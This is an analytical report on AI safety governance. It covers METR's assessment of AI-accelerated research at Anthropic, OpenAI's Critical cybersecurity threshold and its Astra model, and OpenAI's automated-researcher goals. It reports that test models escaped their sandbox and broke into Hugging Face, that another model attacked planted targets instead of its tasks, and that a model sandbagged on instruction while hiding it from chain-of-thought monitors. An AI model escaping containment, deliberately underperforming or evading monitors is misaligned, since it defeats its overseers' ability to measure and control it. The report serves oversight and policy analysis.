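The benchmark index was the main evidence METR could publish. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a pace of roughly two years of progress in one.

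That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices, such as which models to include, also affect the result.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on testing Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's report on testing Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, including three unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR's estimates under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
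| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR's main estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training these models between July and October. People who followed only public releases would have had a weaker case for a lasting change, since they could treat Claude Mythos as a single jump. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

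The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks something like it could be right. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and Ord argues that such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. When he allows for that gain, the index shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez reports both views. Ord's objection is a good one against the published evidence, but readers cannot tell how well it applies to the redacted evidence.

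METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up from an unusually slow start, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic had met the threshold, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much, and the pace of a slow period is too easy to double.

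### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A new method can speed up AI progress without any AI doing research, so the cause of a steeper trend in capability can't be inferred from the trend alone. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up once since 2023 on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

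METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80 percent, to AI, but called this judgement subjective and very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an 80 percent share means that AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

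The interviews help explain how AI assistance could have such a large effect. Researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up. With Claude writing the code, they now try many more, and one told METR that the company was finding promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude." Staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

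The timing of the speedup is weak evidence that AI caused it. Rodriguez cites the fact that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause only later.

Even so, the threshold's condition about causes is not hard to satisfy, because AI only has to be a plausible source of a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate of AI's share is far above that, and half that share would still be enough.

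METR also said it could be wrong about the overall pace. It may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. It may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind what models achieve in practice. In mathematics, for example, progress on benchmarks has not sped up much, while AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

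METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress within twelve months. It changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the study and said it was not confident. If it is right, the threshold's last condition, that acceleration seems likely to increase, would also be met. Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the study.

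### Whether Anthropic had crossed by July

METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

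The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and found that the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

There were also reasons for judging that the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's figure of 1.9 relies partly on models that did not exist in mid-July, so the evidence was weaker then than it looks now. METR also said only that a crossing was plausible, not that it was likely.

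But the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed. If the company thought in July that its next few models would keep up or increase the pace, that expectation counted. An estimate of a factor of just under two, with progress still accelerating, sounds very much like expecting a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR said after reading the study and the policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

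Anthropic handled its biological weapons threshold differently. When it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed that threshold in 2025, it acted as if the model had. Under the same rule, a judgment of "plausible" in August would have been enough for Anthropic to treat the threshold for AI-accelerated research as crossed.

### What the company had to do

Meeting the threshold calls for the security, monitoring, alignment and testing work in Anthropic's own plan, and for risk reports on the results, reviewed by at least one independent outsider. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Because Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of models it expects, it has some time before those models are in use. But they will probably be in use before July 2027, when most of the roadmap's security improvements are due.

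The policy does not specify how soon after the threshold is crossed each part of that plan has to be ready. In its filing, Anthropic gave no new measures or dates and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Rodriguez wants Anthropic to keep its word, and believes this includes security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Anthropic made a somewhat weaker promise, to pursue projects to "explore" how to reach such security. Readers could easily miss the difference, so the company has good reason to spell out what it now intends to do.

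The outside review is the firmest obligation, but even its scope is unclear, because it applies only to heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed the threshold. A doubling in the pace of progress describes the company rather than any one model, and Anthropic based its judgement partly on models it had not yet built. It could therefore argue that none of its current models has crossed the threshold.

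The next risk report, due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, will test this. If the company decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised more than the policy requires. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement that the company would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to the policy, along with new security and safety measures.

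### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state where they depended on missing material. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive, and that an account of exactly what is driving the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He added that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

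His second argument is serious, because if a particular way of using AI agents doubles the pace of research, publishing it would probably speed up every competitor, including the careless ones. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the study at all, and he credits Anthropic for allowing the study. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to rivals.

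The argument is a much weaker justification for how Anthropic described its own position in August. A rival learns almost nothing useful from the difference between "less than two" and "just below two, and plausibly above it", but that difference was the most important fact in the report for anyone judging whether the company had met its threshold. Brinsa's complaint that the public got the verdict without the evidence applies to the METR study, but in August the public did not get the full verdict either.

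The arrangement also leaves the decision to people who have a stake in it. Brinsa identifies McCandlish as the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. McCandlish also helped found the company, oversees its compliance with the policy and defended the redactions in public. He may well be acting honestly in each role, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out, according to The Next Web.

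METR is a useful but limited check on this. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and needs their permission to repeat a study like this, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. It still published a finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, and Anthropic reversed its judgement within a week. Nobody outside the company can tell whether METR's work caused the reversal, but it is hard to believe it had no influence.

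Anthropic could let others check its judgement while still protecting its methods by fixing the baseline rate in advance, publishing its estimated speed-up with a range in every risk report, and letting an outside reviewer who has seen the evidence state whether the threshold has been met. If it had done so in August, readers would have seen an estimate just under two with a range extending well above it, and METR's answer would have appeared with the company's own instead of almost three months later.

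## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and the Astra model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development if a model reaches the top capability level, Critical, until it has specified safeguards to match. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop when it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, and it released Astra 27 days later.

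### The framework after April 2025

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document" and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version was still in force when Astra arrived. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI keeps a separate watch list for abilities that don't yet meet those criteria, including long-range autonomy (working for long stretches without human direction) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

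A model at the High level makes an existing kind of attack easier or more common, while one at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Critical models need safeguards during development because they could do serious harm before release, for example if someone stole one or if it acted against its instructions.

The Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendations on reports about a model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

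Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 rewrite allowed it to release a riskier model with adequate safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

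A new clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This clause drew the sharpest criticism, and both Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus saw it as a race to the bottom.

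The duty to acknowledge the change improves on Google's framework, which lets Google weigh rivals' models without announcing it. But if a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective. The only firm limit is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its August and September announcements about Astra.

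### An unfinished rule for Critical models

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can, again without human help, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

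OpenAI did not say in 2025 what safeguards such a model would need. The framework's appendix gives detailed examples for High models, but for Critical models it requires only that OpenAI "halt further development" until it has specified a standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but underspecified, and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities.

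Leaving the standard open was defensible in April 2025, because it is hard to design defences against abilities that nobody has seen. The halt also gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish the standard. But OpenAI risked writing it with a finished model waiting, when the company would have the most to lose from strict requirements.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about six months before the question arose of whether Astra had reached Critical. It therefore had some warning, but it did not publish a Critical standard in that time.

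### The dispute in July

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model.

Several safety advocates thought OpenAI may already have reached its own Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin said it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the definition supported that view. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

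OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High, but it did not name the unreleased model. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implied that the unreleased model had not qualified.

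The wording allows that answer. Johnson conceded that the flaws the models had used might not count as "all severity levels". A single break-in is also weak evidence that a model could attack many well-defended systems. But a model can also meet the definition with only a new strategy against a well-defended target, and it is harder to see why the incident didn't qualify on that basis. The threshold is of limited use as a public promise if informed readers can't tell whether a well-publicised event meets it.

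The same critics had argued with OpenAI over the framework's wording in February. They said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity, without required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The framework supports either reading, because its description of the risk includes the autonomy condition but the list of required safeguards next to it does not.

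### From doubt to release in four weeks

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based the conclusion on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. As with biological weapons in 2025, the company acted because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

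OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

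On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

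The Critical threshold probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI gave both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the pause as a response to the incident. The threshold's effects are easier to identify in the rules specific to Astra, such as monitoring whenever the model used tools.

Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that the industry needed tools to coordinate this sort of pacing "across labs and across countries." Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said staff whose work did not meet the new requirements would have to wait "as long as it takes," according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

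OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated the model Critical and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic had already held back general release of its Mythos-class models for that reason, but OpenAI also restricted work inside the company, which was new.

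### What the tests found

The main evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both well defended. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The operating system took less than 12 hours. The browser took 29 hours, plus another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, because the version it first attacked lacked some of the usual protections.

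The automated tests are less informative when scores are near the maximum. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, but OpenAI thinks the model may have recalled some of them from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a harder set of tasks.

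Irregular, a security company, ran its own tests. The table gives its results alongside two of OpenAI's.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (OpenAI, best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Attacking software similar to some of OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
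| The seven hardest challenges in that set (Irregular) | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (Irregular) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems at odds with OpenAI's browser and operating system results. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest effort with up to 64 helper agents, which may explain some of the difference. Even if OpenAI's results are accepted, two targets are not obviously "many". The company could have made a reasonable case that Astra was still below Critical, but it chose not to.

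### Safeguards, costs and restrictions

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. To limit misuse, it trained the model to resist attempts to talk it out of its refusals. In a cybersecurity test of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The test did not include the classifiers that OpenAI uses as a further safeguard. Four outside companies looked for ways around the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

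OpenAI limits most of Astra's dangerous abilities to vetted users. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 percent through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets users.

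OpenAI monitors the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to catch harmful actions by the model itself. Inside the company, the monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

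The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, or about one extra chip for every five running a monitored model. Before July, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It later replayed the July activity through the new system, and in that replay the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also believes the safeguards it already had on its public products would have prevented the incident. Anthropic had a similar gap, since its classifiers worked but were not running on contractors' conversations.

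Astra behaved better than Sol in a test of whether models would attack tempting targets instead of doing their assigned work. OpenAI planted the targets around some nearly impossible tasks. Sol attacked them in about 55 percent of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only a narrow situation.

But Astra is harder to monitor, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on launch day. Testers told it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model like Astra sandbagging in secret.

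In some other tests, monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught every harmful one. This is reassuring about attacks but less so about thresholds, because a model that deliberately fails a test may take no suspicious action. OpenAI found this ability mostly by instructing the model to deceive, and has not shown that Astra would do so unprompted. Still, every finding that a model is below a threshold relies on a low score reflecting the model's true ability. OpenAI's framework sensibly assumes a conservative upper bound on that ability when sandbagging is a concern.

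### Did the threshold work?

OpenAI's handling of Astra can be read favourably. The company changed its security rules within a day of deciding that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. It told the public before releasing the model, which Google had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted delays and a large computing bill, and it used the stricter label when the evidence was debatable. It had also never promised to keep a Critical model off the market. The framework allows release once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, decided that they did.

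On the less favourable reading, OpenAI designed the safeguards to fit the launch. It had not published a Critical standard in advance, and it did not make the update it had expected to make before reaching that level. It worked out the requirements in a few weeks, with a valuable product ready for release, and then judged for itself that it had met them. The full report on the safeguards is private. The published summary gives many results but no pass marks, so readers cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5 percent is high enough, though it may be with the other layers in place.

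The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards. From 7 August to 1 September, OpenAI said only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it formally designated Astra Critical, it had its safeguards and had restarted the large run. The full halt therefore never took effect, although OpenAI voluntarily stopped a good deal of work. It may have needed the time to gather evidence. But any company with a rule like this can avoid the halt by delaying the formal decision until its safeguards are ready, so the halt should begin when the company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

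Outside checks were also incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra on tasks where the model acts as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether Astra would evade monitors in practice. A company guided only by its standard could have waited for the institute to finish those tests.

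The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but nobody outside the company knows what evidence would have been enough to stop the launch, or whether the threshold could have stopped it at all. The quick release doesn't prove that the safeguards were weak, because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber protections since February, and the July incident had forced it to start rebuilding its research systems before the Astra test results came back. Without that incident, it would have had much more to build in August.

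### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to suit more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the revision was already under way. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December.

OpenAI has since changed its practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. Holding back that model is better evidence of restraint than the original Astra launch, because OpenAI decided the model was not ready.

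On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access despite the new isolation. The monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Like the summer pause in training, this one followed an incident rather than a test result.

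Until the new version appears, the gap that Astra exposed remains open in biology and self-improvement. For a Critical model in either category, the April 2025 text still requires only a halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. OpenAI has started to prepare in biology by developing four threat scenarios and consulting 25 specialists at a workshop. Astra scored below the provisional Critical line on all four of OpenAI's current biology tests. The company could therefore publish the biology standard now, with pass marks for each safeguard, while no finished model is on hold for lack of it.

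## OpenAI's target dates for an automated AI researcher

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has since said that the intern is finished. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the ability to improve AI as a danger, and requires a halt if a model reaches the Critical level of that ability before OpenAI has specified the safeguards. The researcher planned for March 2028 would be close to that level.

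### A system and a month instead of "AGI"

Altman and Pachocki presented the dates in a livestream. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Altman conceded that the company might "totally fail", but said it was in the public interest to be open about the goal because the potential impacts were so large.

Naming a system also avoids an old argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a standard nobody can check on a particular day. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before Astra's launch in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then introduced the model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." If the company had promised AGI by that month, the two might still disagree about whether it had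 met the target.

In 2025, Pachocki said that OpenAI's automated research intern should handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The automated researcher planned for later would take on larger projects, from forming hypotheses to writing up results, with limited supervision.

OpenAI's language has since become vaguer again. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's September update used the abbreviation RSI, for recursive self-improvement, without spelling it out. He called RSI the company's "new AGI".

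### How the dates shaped the company

Engadget reported that Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the automated researcher was OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The goal brought together the company's work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

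The Information gave the goal of building an automated AI researcher as one reason for OpenAI's heavy focus on coding, since a model that can program can take over many of a researcher's tasks. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that, but it doesn't because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research (work on getting AI to do what people intend) more urgent.

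The largest commitments are in computing. OpenAI planned to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and its $1.4 trillion plan covered about 30 gigawatts of capacity. Altman eventually wanted to add a gigawatt every week, which would cost about $2.4 trillion a year at the plan's average price. The research goal accounts for only part of this capacity, which also serves OpenAI's products. But a company can't wait to order computing power on that scale until a test shows that its automated researcher works.

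The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers. OpenAI says the growth picked up significantly after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The target dates had been public for nine months by then, so the incident, rather than the dates, seems to have prompted the faster growth.

### How OpenAI declared the intern finished

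On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Most of those measurements concerned how much its researchers used coding agents.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power.

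These figures measure how much the agents worked, not how good the work was. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly described the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", since eight hours that an agent spends on a failed experiment count in full. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately treated it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

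Success rates, which are better evidence, generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction. But the definition also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and four to eight hours is at most one working day.

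The best evidence on longer tasks came from the Astra system card, which OpenAI had published three days earlier. One test used 41 problems from the company's research, mostly bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them, or 78 percent. That is impressive, but debugging is only part of an intern's job, and every problem had a known solution.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern,’ and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and awarded the grade. Heaven's account in March had already mentioned tasks lasting a few days, so OpenAI did not invent the definition at the last minute. But the September definition does not require the intern to be "autonomous", as Heaven described it, or to propose experiments reliably, as Pachocki had wanted in 2025. OpenAI could have avoided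 most of this dispute by choosing a set of tasks and a pass mark in 2025 and letting someone else run the test.

### What agents could do by October

OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November, is more useful because it estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. The table combines its figures with details from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

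| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day | About 0.5 (May) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at public prices | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | $11,000 (September) | $23,000 |

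Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar reports that researchers also complained of the agents' weak research judgement and of work that seemed finished but needed a lot of correction.

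OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, which could bias the trend in either direction. The success rate rises if researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, and falls if they come to trust agents and hand over harder work.

The report also covers where the main ideas behind recent models came from. The researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, staff who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

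### What the figures imply for March 2028

A success rate can't go above 100 percent, so it is better to project the odds of success. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the odds rose from 13:87 in March to 35:65 in October, a 3.6-fold increase in seven months. If they keep rising at that rate for another 17 months, agents will complete about 92 percent of these tasks alone by March 2028. The same projection for two-to-four-hour tasks gives almost the same result.

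That would be an excellent assistant, but OpenAI has described a researcher that can run whole projects. Suppose a project takes 20 working days and an agent has a 92 percent chance of getting each day's work right. If a single bad day ruins the project, the agent will finish about 19 percent of its projects. The real figure would probably be higher because agents can find and fix their own mistakes. How much higher depends on how well they do this, which OpenAI's two task ranges barely test.

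Agents' ability to choose what to work on is even harder to project. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. The few accounts of Codex contributing ideas are weak evidence, but they are more relevant to the 2028 target than agents' success rate at monitoring training runs. One pretraining researcher said they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

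It is also unclear how much the agents have sped up research so far. OpenAI asked staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. When a separate question asked about compute instead, the median was 30 percent. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that three people with agents produce as much as five without, or about 1.7 times the output per person. The pace of research would rise by less than that, because experiments need compute as well as labour.

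The models' rate of progress has changed even less. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian site iXBT gives both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent faster, while the agents' running time grew elevenfold between May and October. Most of the models behind the 16.4 figure predate that growth, so the index may soon rise faster. For now, OpenAI's evidence that inputs have accelerated is much better than its evidence that progress has.

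The measurements therefore make it plausible that agents will do most day-long research jobs by March 2028, but they don't establish that AI will be able to replace the person who assigns them.

### A goal that is also a danger level

OpenAI has tracked AI self-improvement as a separate category of danger since April 2025. The table shows that category's two danger levels next to the two targets and uses Kahn's description of the automated researcher.

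| Level or target | What the system does | What it means for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Target for September 2026, declared met |
| High | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Requires security controls that meet the High standard |
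| Automated researcher | Sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human input | Target for March 2028 |
| Critical | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Requires a halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards |

An intern is less useful than a good mid-career engineer, so OpenAI did not contradict itself in early September when it announced the intern and rated GPT-6 Astra below High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first model the company had released at that level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High.

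OpenAI's staff seem to agree with the rating. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a human mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This comparison closely matches the definition of High, though the poll was small and measured preference rather than impact.

An unreleased model could have reached High before the first released one did. In this category, the earlier date would matter more than the release date, because a model that speeds up OpenAI's research does so inside the company.

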